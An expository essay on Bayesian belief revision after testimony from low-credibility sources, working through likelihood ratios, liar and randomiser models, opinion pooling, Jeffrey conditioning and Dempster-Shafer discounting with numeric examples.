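# How a Bayesian agent should revise its beliefs after a message from a source it barely trusts

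## Belief, evidence and three ways a source can lack credibility

Bayesian epistemology is a branch of philosophy that treats belief as a matter of degree and studies how those degrees should change with new evidence. Much of people's evidence is testimony, meaning what others tell them, and some of it comes from sources they barely trust, such as a salesman, a political opponent or an anonymous account online. Suppose such a source makes a persuasive case against something the hearer believes. The hearer could shift a little towards the source's view, ignore the message, or treat the source's opposition as evidence for the original belief. Philosophers, statisticians, economists and physicists have all proposed rules for this situation, and the rules differ on both the direction and the size of the change.

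The receiver, in what follows, is the agent whose beliefs may change. The source is the person or body that sends the message.

### Degrees of belief and conditioning

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* sets out two core norms. One is probabilism, which governs beliefs at a single moment. It requires that the probabilities of a set of possibilities, exactly one of which must hold, are never negative and add up to 1. A receiver who gives a claim H a probability of 0.7 must therefore give not-H a probability of 0.3.

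The other norm, conditioning, governs how beliefs change. When the receiver learns some evidence E, it sets the probability of every possibility that conflicts with E to zero, then scales up the rest by a common factor so that they add up to 1. This keeps their ratios the same, so if two possibilities both fit E and the receiver thought one was twice as probable as the other, it should still think so afterwards. The new probability of H is P(H|E), the old probability of H given E. The receiver's probability before the evidence is the prior, and its probability afterwards is the posterior.

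The rule requires that E be everything the receiver has just learned and that the receiver be certain of it. Jeffrey conditioning, a later generalisation, does not require certainty.

Suppose a receiver gives a probability of 0.7 to H, for example that a closed bridge will reopen this month. A source the receiver distrusts then either flatly denies H or says that the probability of H is 0.1.

For comparison, we begin with a better source, which denies H in 80% of the cases where H is false and 20% of the cases where H is true. In 100 situations like the present one, H would be true in 70, and the source would deny it in 14 of those. H would be false in the other 30, and the source would deny it in 24. When the denial arrives, the receiver can rule out the 62 situations without one. H is true in 14 of the remaining 38, so the posterior is 14/38, or about 0.37.

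The odds form of Bayes' rule gives the same answer with less counting. For a message m that makes a claim C, Bayes' rule reads P(C|m) = P(m|C) × P(C) / P(m). Write the same line for "not C", divide one by the other, and P(m) cancels:

P(C|m) / P(not C|m) = [P(C) / P(not C)] × [P(m|C) / P(m|not C)]

The posterior odds equal the prior odds times the last fraction, the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the message if its claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. When the source denies H, the claim is that H is false, so the prior odds on the claim are 3 to 7. The likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.2 = 4, so the posterior odds are 12 to 7. The probability that H is false is therefore 0.63, and the probability of H is 0.37, as before.

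Hahn, Harris and Corner (2009), in *Argument Content and Argument Source*, use the likelihood ratio to measure how informative a piece of evidence is. A ratio above 1 raises the receiver's belief in the claim, a ratio below 1 lowers it, and a ratio of exactly 1 leaves it unchanged. The absolute probabilities don't matter as long as their ratio is the same. A taciturn source who denies H in 8% of the cases where it is false and 2% of the cases where it is true has the same effect, when the denial comes, as a source who denies it in 80% and 20% of those cases.

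### What the receiver learns from a message

The receiver has learned that this source denied H, not that H is false. The source could deny H whether H is true or false, and the receiver can be quite certain that the denial happened while remaining unsure about H. If the receiver instead conditioned on the content of the denial, that H is false, the probability of H would fall from 0.7 to 0 no matter who was speaking. Nobody recommends this for a distrusted source, and conditioning does not require it.

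Hahn and colleagues build the distinction into their model by using separate variables for the hypothesis, the reliability of the source, and the report, which depends on the other two. To test whether people also draw the distinction, they had 97 sixth-form students in South Wales read short dialogues in one experiment. In one dialogue, a speaker argues that a new drug is safe because fifty experiments (in another version, a single experiment) found no side effects. The speaker had read this either in the journal *Science* or in a circular email from an address that promised "exciting news". The students rated how convinced the listener should be, from 0 to 10. They gave much higher ratings when the source was *Science*, although the sentence about the experiments was the same. Strong evidence from *Science* also scored higher than the sum of the separate effects of source and evidence,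 which fits the Bayesian account, in which the quality of the source and the strength of the message multiply.

A receiver may doubt where evidence came from even when it is described honestly. In *Belief Updating without Complete Trust*, Noor and Yang (2026) point out that a fully rational receiver who suspects the sender has hidden motives for lying will interpret information differently from how the sender presents it. The receiver applies Bayes' rule using its own likelihoods, so if a source claims to be right nine times out of ten, the receiver can use a different figure.

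The receiver needs more of these likelihoods to update on a stated probability than on a flat denial. A source who said 0.1 could have said 0.35, 0.9 or any other probability, so the receiver must judge how likely the source was to say 0.1 if H is true and how likely if H is false. Allahverdyan and Galstyan (2014), in *Opinion Dynamics with Confirmation Bias*, write the Bayesian treatment this way, with a probability density over the opinions a source might express in each state of the world. They object that assuming a receiver has these densities may be too much. The objection has some force for a stranger's opinion, but less for that of a weather forecaster with a long public record.

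The right answer under this procedure need not be 0.1, or even a low number. If a forecaster announces a 10% chance of rain every day of the year, today's announcement gives the receiver no evidence about whether it will rain.

A stated probability does, however, allow a shortcut that a likelihood-based treatment does not use. It is the same kind of number as the receiver's own opinion, so the receiver can average the two:

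new probability = ε × 0.7 + (1 − ε) × 0.1

Here ε is the self-weight, the weight the receiver gives to their own opinion, and the source gets the remaining 1 − ε. With ε at 0.9, the receiver ends at 0.64. Statisticians call this method linear pooling. Allahverdyan and Galstyan use it as the first step of their own rule. In one interpretation they give, the weight reflects credibility, so a more credible source gets a larger 1 − ε. The formula also works for a flat denial if the receiver treats it as a stated probability of 0, though a person who says "H is false" in conversation rarely means to rule H out completely.

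### Uninformative, biased and anti-reliable sources

"Low credibility" covers at least three different relations between what a source says and what is true, and these relations have different likelihood ratios.

An uninformative source sends messages that are unrelated to the truth. For example, a neighbour who predicts rain every morning is right on every wet day, but the prediction is exactly as probable on dry days, so the likelihood ratio is 1. Noor and Yang equivalently define a signal as uninformative when it has the same probability in every state of the world. The receiver should therefore keep its prior belief and not treat the neighbour's forecast as a sign of sunshine.

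A biased source does respond to the truth but leans in a known direction. Noor and Yang mention letters of recommendation, where an enthusiastic letter is by convention an endorsement but the reader has to judge its strength partly from hints and omissions. Suppose a professor writes "outstanding" about 90% of strong students and 60% of weak ones. The likelihood ratio for "this student is strong" is 1.5, so the praise is weak evidence that the student is strong. If all the professor's other letters say "good", those go to 10% of the strong students and 40% of the weak ones, so a reader who knows the professor's habits should think *less* of a student described as good, even though the word is favourable.

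An anti-reliable source is more likely to assert a claim when it is false than when it is true, so the likelihood ratio is below 1. An example is an angler who knows the river well and sends rivals to the empty bank. A rival who knows this has reason to try the other bank. Hahn and colleagues give the example of a liar, noting that if we believe someone is a liar, we will take the opposite of what they say to be more likely true. This holds only if the liar can track the truth and reverse it, which takes knowledge. A car dealer who praises every vehicle on the lot says many false things, but the praise is just as probable for a good car as for a bad one, so it is uninformative. The angler is as useful as an honest guide to anyone who recognizes the deception, because a likelihood ratio of 1/4 changes the odds by the same factor as a ratio of 4, in the opposite direction.

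With figures chosen purely for illustration, the conditions look like this when the source flatly denies H and the receiver starts at 0.7:

| Source | Chance of a denial if H is false | Chance of a denial if H is true | Likelihood ratio | Posterior for H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly reliable (for comparison) | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4 | 0.37 |
| Uninformative | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.70 |
| Biased towards denial | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.61 |
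| Anti-reliable | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.82 |

The prior and the source's message are the same in every row. A receiver who knows only that the source has little credibility does not yet know whether to lower, keep or raise its belief.

The receiver will often be unsure which condition holds. Hahn and colleagues handle uncertainty about reliability by averaging the probability of the report, given H, over reliable and unreliable sources, weighting each by how likely the receiver thinks that kind of source is. The same method works for the three conditions here, provided the receiver thinks the kind of source is independent of whether H is true. Suppose the receiver assigns probabilities of 0.5 to the source being uninformative, 0.3 to its being biased and 0.2 to its being anti-reliable. The denial then has a probability of 0.73 if H is false and 0.70 if H is true, which gives a ratio of 1.04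 and a posterior of 0.69. The denial still slightly lowers the receiver's belief in H, because the possibility that the source is biased slightly outweighs the one-in-five chance that it reverses the truth. With other probabilities, the denial could raise that belief.

### Movement away and the four views

Movement away is a change of belief in the direction opposite to the sender's position. If the receiver gives H a probability of 0.7 and the source denies H or puts it at 0.1, any posterior above 0.7 is movement away. A receiver who stays at 0.7 has only not been persuaded. Psychologists call movement away a boomerang or backfire effect, which Zhao and Fink, in *Proattitudinal versus counterattitudinal messages*, define as movement of a recipient's belief, attitude or behaviour contrary to the position the message advocates.

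The name "boomerang effect" dates back to at least 1943, when the sociologists Robert Merton and Paul Lazarsfeld used it in a paper on wartime propaganda (Jeřábek, 2011, *Merton and Lazarsfeld*). Cooper and Schneider's 1948 study of an anti-discrimination film, *Don't Be a Sucker*, also has a section on boomerang effects. Writers often trace the name to a later book, *Communication and Persuasion* (1953), by the psychologists Carl Hovland, Irving Janis and Harold Kelley.

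The definition concerns only the direction in which a belief changes. It covers both the rival who has worked out what the angler intends and someone who becomes surer of their original view out of annoyance at being lectured. How often experiments find either response is a separate question from what a receiver ought to do.

There are four main views on how the receiver should revise its beliefs. The first is that it should condition on the fact that this source sent this message, using a likelihood ratio that fits what it knows about the source. The second is that it should give the source's opinion a small positive weight, and never give any source a negative one. The third is that it should give a sufficiently distrusted source a negative weight, so that its belief moves away from the sender's. It does this by letting the self-weight ε rise above 1, which *Extended probabilities and their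 application to statistical inference* (2021) interprets as extremely low credibility. The fourth is that the receiver should work out why the sender chose this message over the others available, and draw conclusions about H from that choice.

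## First view: condition on the fact that the source said it

The first view adds almost nothing to the Bayesian account above. The receiver conditions on the fact that this source sent this message, as it would on a thermometer reading or a blood test result. It treats a hostile politician's statement the same way, but with different likelihoods.

The physicist E. T. Jaynes defended this approach in *Probability Theory: The Logic of Science* (2003), in a passage reproduced in the blog post *Converging and diverging views* (2009). He applies it even to laboratory results and the evening news, treating them as claims by a colleague or a reporter. Scientists agree quickly because they think their colleagues very rarely deceive them. Political audiences suspect nearly every speaker of self-interest or ideology, so similar reports do much less to bring them to agreement. On Jaynes's account,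 both groups may be reasoning correctly from different likelihoods.

The main advantage of this view is that it needs no separate rule for distrust. Hahn and colleagues point out that once the receiver has averaged over its uncertainty about the source, the source and message together amount to one more likelihood ratio to use in Bayes' rule. The receiver's beliefs about the source determine both the direction and the size of the change, so it never has to decide separately whether a bad source deserves a small weight, no weight or a negative one.

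Doubt about the source also limits how far a strong message can move the receiver. Hahn and colleagues consider a receiver who starts at 0.5 and thinks there is a 60% chance that the source is reliable. They plot the receiver's belief as the likelihood ratio of the reported evidence rises to about ten trillion. Evidence that strong would make the receiver almost certain if the source were fully reliable, but here the receiver's belief levels off well short of certainty, because the report might be wrong however strong the evidence it describes.

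### A source that either knows or guesses

The simplest model of a doubtful source comes from the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann. Their *Coherence, Belief Expansion and Bayesian Networks* contrasts truth-tellers, who are fully reliable, with randomisers, who flip a coin to decide whether to affirm or deny a proposition. In a later version, which Henderson and Gebharter analyse in *The role of source reliability in belief polarisation*, the receiver does not know which kind the source is. The source reports the truth with probability r. Otherwise it asserts the claim C with probability a, whether C is true or false.

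If C is true, the source may assert it either because it is a truth-teller or because it is a randomiser that happens to assert C. If C is false, only a randomiser could assert it.

P(m|C) = r + (1 − r)a

P(m|not C) = (1 − r)a

Dividing the first line by the second gives the likelihood ratio:

P(m|C) / P(m|not C) = 1 + r / ((1 − r)a)

The fraction on the right cannot be negative, so the ratio never falls below 1. It equals 1 when r is 0 and grows without limit as r approaches 1. In this model, the receiver can ignore a worthless source, but no source can lower the receiver's confidence in a claim by asserting it.

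When the receiver who gives H a probability of 0.7 hears a denial, the claim is "H is false", and a is the chance that a randomiser would deny H. If r is 0.1 and a is 0.5, the ratio is 1.22 and the probability of H drops to 0.66. If r is 0.01 and a is still 0.5, the probability of H drops only to 0.696.

The receiver's prior for H appears nowhere in the ratio. Henderson and Gebharter conclude that two people who share this model must move in the same direction after a single report, even if one was nearly sure of H and the other nearly sure it was false. Finding a message implausible is therefore no reason, in this model, to move away from it. (It may be a reason to think less of the source, which is a separate question.)

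The value of a can matter more than the value of r. Palonen (2016), in *A Bayesian baseline for belief in uncommon events*, credits the philosopher John Earman with the point that a receiver needs the probability that the witness would make this particular claim and be wrong, not just the witness's general error rate. Palonen's example is a witness who says that John Doe won the lottery. Suppose there are a million tickets, one of them John Doe's, and the witness knows the result with probability 0.1 and otherwise names a ticket-holder at random. A random guess would be John Doe only one time in a million, so the likelihood ratio is about 111,000. The probability that John Doe won rises from one in a million to one in ten.

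That calculation fails if the witness is John Doe's brother and likes to joke, because a false report would then name John Doe. The value of a also varies among persuasive messages. It is low for a detailed account that an uninformed person would struggle to invent, and higher for a slogan, which anyone can produce. A car dealer who praises every vehicle has an a of 1, so the praise provides as little support as this model allows. If the message contains an argument that the receiver can check, the receiver learns more than that the source said it, and should also condition on the result of the check.

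### Adding a liar

Bovens and Hartmann note that confidence in a claim would drop if the people asserting it were worse than randomisers, but they exclude such sources by assuming that each is more likely to assert a true proposition than a false one. Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2015), in *The Bi-directional Relationship Between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, contrast this with a model by the philosophers Erik Olsson and Staffan Angere, in which a source can fall anywhere on a scale from reliable through uninformative to anti-reliable.

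A third type brings this possibility into the simpler model. Let the source be a truth-teller with probability t, a randomiser with probability n, or a liar with probability l, where the three add up to 1 and do not depend on whether C is true. The liar knows the truth and always asserts the opposite. A true claim can now come from a truth-teller or a randomiser, and a false one from a liar or a randomiser:

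P(m|C) / P(m|not C) = (t + na) / (l + na)

The term na appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so the ratio is below 1 exactly when l is greater than t. The receiver should become less confident that the message is true if it thinks the source is more likely to be an informed liar than an informed truth-teller.

Suppose the receiver gives H a probability of 0.7 and sets t at 0.1, n at 0.6, l at 0.3 and a at 0.5. The likelihood ratio is 0.4/0.6, or two-thirds. If the source denies H, the odds that H is false fall from 3:7 to 2:7, and the probability of H rises to about 0.78. If the source asserts H, the odds on H fall from 7:3 to 14:9, and its probability falls to about 0.61.

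The next table keeps t at 0.1 and a at 0.5 and changes only how the remaining 0.9 divides between randomiser and liar.

| Truth-teller (t) | Randomiser (n) | Liar (l) | Likelihood ratio | P(H) after a denial | P(H) after an assertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 1.22 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.61 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.95 | 0.21 |

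All four receivers would agree that there is only a one-in-ten chance that the source knows the truth and is telling it. They still have good reason to react very differently, because they disagree about what the source does the rest of the time.

The last two columns either both equal the prior or fall on opposite sides of it, because under conditioning the average of the possible posteriors, weighted by how probable each message is, equals the prior. In the third row, the source denies H with probability 0.54 and asserts it with probability 0.46, and 0.54 × 0.78 + 0.46 × 0.61 comes to 0.70. So a receiver who becomes more confident in H when a rival denies it must become less confident when the same rival affirms it. Many partisans would count a rival's denial as evidence for H and would also have counted its agreement as evidence for H, saying that even the other side admits it, but one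 fixed picture of the source can't support both inferences.

### Jaynes's three viewers

Jaynes illustrates the role of trust with a Mr N, who makes the sensational claim on television that a commonly used drug is unsafe. XYZ Homework's *Statistical Inference for Everyone*, an open textbook, repeats the example with its numbers. Three viewers all think that Mr N would certainly make the announcement if the drug were unsafe, but they disagree about how likely he would be to make it if the drug were safe.

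| Viewer | Prior that the drug is safe | Chance of the announcement if it is safe | Likelihood ratio for "unsafe" | Posterior that it is safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, who trusts Mr N | 0.9 | 0.01 | 100 | 0.083 |
| B, who mildly distrusts him | 0.1 | 0.3 | 3.3 | 0.032 |
| C, who strongly distrusts him | 0.9 | 0.99 | 1.01 | 0.899 |

A and C start with the same opinion of the drug and end far apart. All three viewers move towards Mr N, but C moves by only a thousandth, so the gap between B and C grows from 0.8 to about 0.87. A wider gap therefore doesn't show that the announcement drove anyone in the wrong direction.

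None of the first three viewers could have become more confident that the drug is safe after hearing Mr N's announcement. If the announcement is certain when the drug is unsafe, it can't be more probable when the drug is safe, so the ratio can't fall below 1. A viewer with a different theory of Mr N could become more confident. Suppose a fourth viewer believes that a competitor pays him to attack good drugs and that he often leaves bad ones alone because they will fail on their own. This viewer gives the announcement a probability of 0.99 if the drug is safe and 0.5 if it is unsafe. Hearing it raises the fourth viewer's probability that the drug is safe from 0.9 to about 0.95.

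Whether a report raises or lowers belief in a claim depends on the likelihoods, so Jaynes's summary of when a claim backfires is too strong. In his passage on controversy, he returns to the example of a report that a Mrs Stewart had performed an astonishing feat of extrasensory perception under proper controls. He says that if we think the feat less probable than our being deceived, hearing the claim has the opposite effect to the one the claimant intended. But this condition compares only the priors. Suppose there are 1,000 situations like this one. In one, the feat is genuine and the researcher reports it. In ten, there is deception and the researcher reports the feat anyway. In the other 989, nobody reports anything. After the report, 11 situations remain, and deception is still ten times as probable as the feat. The report has badly damaged the researcher's reputation with this receiver,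 but it has also raised the probability of the feat from 0.001 to about 0.09.

A commenter on *Converging and diverging views* makes much the same objection. The commenter argues that a deceitful opponent's factual claim should never lower the listener's belief in it, because an opponent whose claim was false could keep quiet and avoid being exposed as a fraud. This is a good argument about claims that anyone can check, but the paid critic of good drugs shows that "never" is too strong. Most partisans repeat whatever helps their side, true or not, so they are randomisers with a high a, and their claims have a ratio close to 1, probably slightly above it.

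Mixed evidence can also make people seem to move away from what a source said. Henderson and Gebharter describe two people, Alice and Bob, who give H probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25. They hear one source support H and a second, independent source deny it. Alice thinks the first source is reliable with probability 0.6 and the second with probability 0.4, Bob has these the other way round, and a is 0.4. The model then gives H a probability of about 0.87 for Alice and 0.20 for Bob, so the same evidence has moved them in opposite directions, even though the model contains no liars. Either report alone would have moved both of them towards what it said, but each person put more trust in the source that agreed with their initial view.

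### Being wrong a lot is not enough

The distinction between a source that fails to track the truth and one that tracks falsehood also appears in work on self-doubt. In *I Can't Believe I'm Stupid* (2005), the philosophers Andy Egan and Adam Elga argue that learning that a faculty is unreliable calls for a very different response from learning that it is anti-reliable. An anti-expert on a subject is someone whose confident opinions about it tend to be false, and they argue that there are strict limits on how far people can reasonably regard themselves as anti-experts. Someone who knows that she gives H a probability of 0.9 cannot also think it more than 10% likely that this opinion is wrong, because that would mean giving not-H more than 0.1. If she came to believe she was an anti-expert about H, she would have to give up her confidence in H. This limit doesn't apply to her view of other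 people, so she can think a stranger almost certain to be wrong about H and treat his opinion as evidence for the opposite.

She may rarely meet such a stranger. Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in *Reversed Stupidity Is Not Intelligence*, a 2007 blog post, that a listener usually can't reach the truth by negating the conclusions of bad reasoning. Readers discussing the post at Overcoming Bias quote his comparison with a car, which will not drive backwards at 200 miles an hour however badly its engine is broken. Someone who guesses the answers to true-or-false questions gets about half of them right. To do much worse, a person needs information about the answers or an error that consistently reverses them, such as holding a map upside down.

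Yudkowsky's best-known example concerns flying saucers. In a later essay that Econlib (2011) quotes, he writes that many embarrassing people believe in them, and that this cannot be evidence against aliens unless aliens would suppress flying-saucer cults. In terms of likelihood ratios, the cults count against aliens only if they are less probable in a world with aliens than in a world without them. Hardly anyone believes they are, and the cults exist because of facts about people that would be much the same with or without aliens.

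Foolish believers can still be relevant under this argument. One reader replies at Econlib that the cultists are a reason to be more sceptical of reported sightings, since the witnesses are probably cultists too. In Bovens and Hartmann's model, the cultists raise a, the probability that an uninformed person would report a sighting. With r at 0.1, a report has a likelihood ratio of about 12 if a is 1%, but only 1.2 if a is 50%. Learning that enthusiasts are common therefore weakens the support that the reports seemed to give. It can lower a receiver's confidence in aliens, but only back towards its level before the reports.

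A commenter at Overcoming Bias offers a cleverer exception. Of a hundred measuring devices, ninety are broken and give random answers, while ten track the truth well. Ninety devices read A and ten read B. The commenter opens one of the ten that read B, finds that it is broken, and takes this as strong evidence against B. If the working devices always agree with one another, then either they all read A or they are exactly the ten that read B. Finding a broken device among those ten rules out the second possibility, so the commenter is right. The broken device's own reading was random, so the evidence came from what its being broken implied about the other ninety-nine. The commenter could work this out only by knowing how many devices worked and how the readings were split. A person who rejects an idea after meeting one foolish supporter rarely has comparable information.

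### Where the likelihoods come from

The obvious objection is that receivers seldom know the values of t, n, l and a. A voter, for example, isn't given them for a candidate. Allahverdyan and Galstyan doubt whether a receiver could know how a source's opinions depend on the truth, and that doubt applies here too.

To find the direction of the change, the receiver only needs to compare l with t roughly. If the source is more likely to know the answer and want the receiver to get it wrong than to know it and want the receiver to get it right, the message should lower the receiver's belief in the claim. This is true of an angler talking to rivals about a river, and it might be true of a poker player describing a hand. It isn't true of a relative who passes on health rumours, because the relative has no better access to the truth than anyone else and so belongs almost entirely to n.

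The size of the change is harder to determine, but it is bounded. With t at 0.1, n at 0.6 and l at 0.3, a receiver who hears a denial ends at 0.75 if a randomiser would always deny H, and just under 0.875 if it almost never would. Even a receiver with no idea what a is can conclude that the answer lies between those two figures, above the prior of 0.7.

A record of past claims helps if the receiver compares how often the source asserts a claim when it is true with how often it does so when it is false. An error rate above half does not by itself justify believing the opposite of what the source says. If 80 of the 100 cars on the lot are bad, a dealer who praises them all is wrong 80% of the time, but the praise is uninformative because it is the same for good and bad cars.

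A receiver with no record of a source can spread its uncertainty over the possible likelihoods. Bovens and Hartmann consider a receiver who knows only that its sources are better than randomisers and less than fully reliable. If p is the chance that a source asserts a true claim and q is the chance that it asserts a false one, they treat every pair with p greater than q as equally probable and average the posterior over these pairs. After a single denial of H, their formula lowers the receiver's probability for H from 0.7 to 0.48. Strict conditioning averages the likelihoods first, giving 2/3 for p and 1/3 for q, so the ratio is 2 and the probability falls only to 0.54.

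Both figures lie on the source's side of 0.7 because of the assumption that p exceeds q. Palonen makes a similar assumption in his treatment of unknown reliability. He uses a long run of testimony to narrow down a witness's error rate, but he restricts that rate to between 0 and 20% from the outset, so his witnesses cannot be anti-reliable. That may be reasonable for eyewitnesses, but it ignores the possibility that a source the receiver barely trusts is anti-reliable. If p need not exceed q and every pair of values is equally probable, the averages of p and q are both 1/2 and their ratio is 1. A receiver who has no idea whether the source leans towards truth or falsehood should therefore stay at 0.7 until there is a positive reason to move in either direction.

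Collins and colleagues remark that the less a receiver knows about a source, the more appropriate a minimal model such as Bovens and Hartmann's may be. For an anonymous online account, that means treating the source as mostly a randomiser and shifting belief slightly towards its claim or not at all. The liar type is worth adding when the receiver knows something specific about what the source wants and what it knows. Even then, the model holds the liar's habits fixed, although a liar who expects the receiver to believe the opposite of what it says has a reason to tell the truth. The fourth view covers this complication.

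## Second view: give the source a small weight, but never a negative one

People who hold the second view think that receivers seldom know the likelihoods that conditioning requires, even when the message is clear. They therefore think the receiver should start from the content of the message and weight it by the source's credibility. The weight is zero for a worthless source and never negative, so distrust alone cannot push the receiver away from what the source said.

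*Inertial Updating with General Information* (Dominiak, Kovach and Tserenjigmid, 2025) makes this argument with the example of someone considering a medical treatment. An AI-assisted assessment reports that 80% of similar patients improved. The person understands the report, but is unlikely to have worked out beforehand every report the system could give and how probable each would be if the treatment works and if it doesn't.

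They also prove that the advice to use Bayes' rule excludes very little until something fixes the likelihoods. Any rule for changing beliefs agrees with Bayes' rule under some set of likelihoods, provided it meets one mild condition: when the receiver hears that an event has happened, every possibility outside the event becomes less probable and none inside it does. A defender of the first view can answer that receivers aren't free to choose any likelihoods they like. Someone who thinks a source is more likely to be an informed truth-teller than an informed liar has already ruled out moving away from its claims. The result matters more when the receiver knows nothing about the source.

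### Averaging the two opinions

The simplest rule of this kind is linear pooling, the weighted average that moved the receiver's probability from 0.7 to 0.64 when a source with a weight of 0.1 reported 0.1. Elkin and Pettigrew define the weights in *Opinion Pooling* as non-negative numbers that add up to 1.

One reason not to go below zero is that the weight may be a probability, which can't be negative. In an interpretation that Allahverdyan and Galstyan describe, the source's weight is the receiver's probability that the source's opinion, and not the receiver's own, is the true description of the world. Zero can also be a natural weight. In an example by the philosopher Jennifer Lackey, a colleague named Harry hears someone add up conference attendees and objects that 2 + 2 does not equal 4. Zero suits Harry because his objection is no reason to doubt the sum and hardly a reason to become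 surer of it. Elkin and Pettigrew think this may be a case for giving one person all the weight.

Linear pooling also satisfies a principle that Elkin and Pettigrew call Boundedness, which requires the pooled probability to lie between the lowest and highest individual probabilities. If the receiver is at 0.7 and the source is at 0.1, the receiver therefore cannot move above 0.7, away from the source.

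Logarithmic pooling, also called geometric pooling, multiplies the opinions instead of adding them. The receiver first raises each probability to the power of its weight, then rescales the products to add up to 1. In the example, the odds of H become (7/3)^0.9 × (1/9)^0.1, or about 1.72, so the probability of H is about 0.63.

The two rules give similar answers here but differ sharply when the source's probability is extreme. If the source puts H at one in a million, linear pooling gives 0.63 and logarithmic pooling gives 0.35. If the source puts H at exactly zero, logarithmic pooling gives zero for any positive weight on the source. A receiver who uses logarithmic pooling must therefore not treat a distrusted source's flat denial as a probability of zero.

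Boundedness is disputable even between people who trust each other. Elkin and Pettigrew discuss an example from the philosopher David Christensen, in which a doctor is 97% confident about a dosage and learns that an equally qualified colleague is 96% confident. It seems the first doctor should become more confident, although every average of the two figures is below 97%. Multiplicative pooling allows this when the weights add up to more than 1. Suppose the receiver gives its own opinion a weight of 1 and the source a weight of 0.1. A source who says 0.1 then lowers the receiver's probability from 0.7 to 0.65, but a source who says 0.6 raises it to 0.71, because any figure above one half counts as evidence for H under this rule.

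Allahverdyan and Galstyan, by contrast, count it against Bayesian updating that a receiver may change its opinion after hearing from a source who holds exactly the same one. Whether it should change depends on what the source's opinion is based on. If both doctors have read the same chart, the colleague's 96% adds little, but if they have run separate tests, it adds a lot. Dietrich and List, in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, likewise choose between geometric and multiplicative pooling according to whether people's opinions rest on shared or private information. They argue that linear pooling has a procedural justification but not an epistemic one. Romeijn (2020), however, in *An Interpretation of Weights in Linear Opinion Pooling*, starts from the fact that linear pooling can sometimes be represented as conditioning on other people's opinions.

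Repetition is a more practical problem. Allahverdyan and Galstyan object that a receiver who keeps applying Bayes' rule to the same opinion, with the same likelihoods, ends up certain, when one would expect it to settle at the source's view, as it does under repeated averaging. But a receiver who conditions properly would not reuse those likelihoods, because a source that has denied H once will probably deny it again whether or not H is true. Averaging doesn't adjust for repetition, so a source with a weight of only 0.1 that reports a probability of 0.1 ten times lowers the receiver's probability for H from 0.7 to 0.31.

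### Imposing a probability or supplying a ratio

A receiver who lowers its probability for H from 0.7 to 0.64 also has to adjust other beliefs. Suppose it originally assigned probabilities of 0.7 to the bridge reopening this month, 0.2 to next month and 0.1 to later. Jeffrey conditioning keeps the ratio between the last two, so they become 0.24 and 0.12. In *Jeffrey Pooling*, Pettigrew and Weisberg study receivers who pool opinions on one proposition and then use Jeffrey conditioning to adjust the rest of their beliefs.

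In Jeffrey's example, a person who looks at a cloth by candlelight may become more confident that it is green without being able to state what they learned. Jeffrey's rule takes the new probabilities as given and uses them to update other beliefs. Ordinary conditioning is the special case in which one of the new probabilities is 1.

The rule does not specify what the new probability of H should be. If the receiver adopted the source's figure, it would end at 0.1 whatever its prior, as if it trusted the source completely. *Belief Revision in Probability Theory* (2013) describes the difference as one between abandoning an earlier opinion and adjusting it.

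The computer scientist Judea Pearl proposed an alternative called virtual evidence, in which the receiver multiplies its prior odds by a likelihood ratio that it supplies itself. If the receiver reads "0.1" as evidence that favours not-H by nine to one, the odds on H fall from 7:3 to 7:27 and its probability becomes 0.21, so the result still depends on the prior. *The Mathematics of Changing one's Mind* (2018) suggests that Jeffrey's rule suits correcting existing beliefs and Pearl's suits improving them. Experiments in *Uncertain Evidence in Probabilistic Models and Stochastic Simulators* (2022) show that confusing the two can matter a great deal.

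A receiver who barely trusts the source could use a ratio much closer to 1, such as 1.1, without listing everything the source might have said. It should neither impose 0.1 nor use the full ratio of nine. This is close to the first view. Pearl's method also allows ratios below 1, which give the source a negative weight, so ruling out negative weights requires a further assumption.

Unlike averaging, updating by ratios gives the same result whatever order the messages arrive in. Suppose a receiver starts at 0.7 and averages in two sources, one saying 0.1 and the other 0.9, each with a weight of 0.1. She ends at 0.666 if the 0.9 comes last and 0.658 if the 0.1 does. Pettigrew and Weisberg show that, when Jeffrey conditioning carries the changes to other beliefs, the only standard pooling rule that avoids this dependence on order is "upco", the form of multiplicative pooling that gives every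 opinion a weight of 1.

### Moving part of the claim to "don't know"

Ordinary probability divides all of a receiver's confidence between H and not-H. Dempster–Shafer theory also lets some of it rest on "H or not-H", meaning "don't know". *Conservative, Proportional and Optimistic Contextual Discounting in the Belief Functions Theory* (2013) gives Glenn Shafer's original method for weakening a doubtful source, in which the receiver scales down every part of the source's claim and moves the rest to "don't know". When the source's reliability is zero, all the confidence goes to "don't know", a state that *Evidence combination for a large number of sources* (2017) calls the vacuous belief function.

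If the receiver trusts a flat denial to degree 0.1, then 0.1 of the claim stays on not-H and 0.9 moves to "don't know". The receiver then combines the weakened claim with its prior by Dempster's rule, the two-step procedure that *Analysis and Extension of the Evidential Reasoning Algorithm* (2019) sets out. It multiplies each part of its own opinion by each part of the source's claim, drops the contradictory pairs and rescales the rest:

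- H with "don't know" supports H: 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63.
- Not-H with either part of the claim supports not-H: 0.3 × (0.1 + 0.9) = 0.30.
- H with not-H is a contradiction: 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07, which the receiver drops.

The new probability of H is 0.63/0.93, or about 0.68.

Conditioning gives exactly the same answer for one kind of source. Suppose the source reports the truth with probability 0.1 and otherwise denies H whether or not it is true. In 100 situations like this one, H would be true in 70, and the source would tell the truth in seven of those and deny H in the other 63. H would be false in 30, and the source would deny it in all of them. So H is true in 63 of the 93 situations in which the source denies it.

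Discounting therefore still involves an assumption about how the message arose. It is equivalent to assuming that the source, when unreliable, would have made the claim anyway. This is true of the car dealer. A source that knows the truth just as often but otherwise flips a coin should have slightly more influence, which is why its denial lowered the receiver's belief to 0.66 under the first view.

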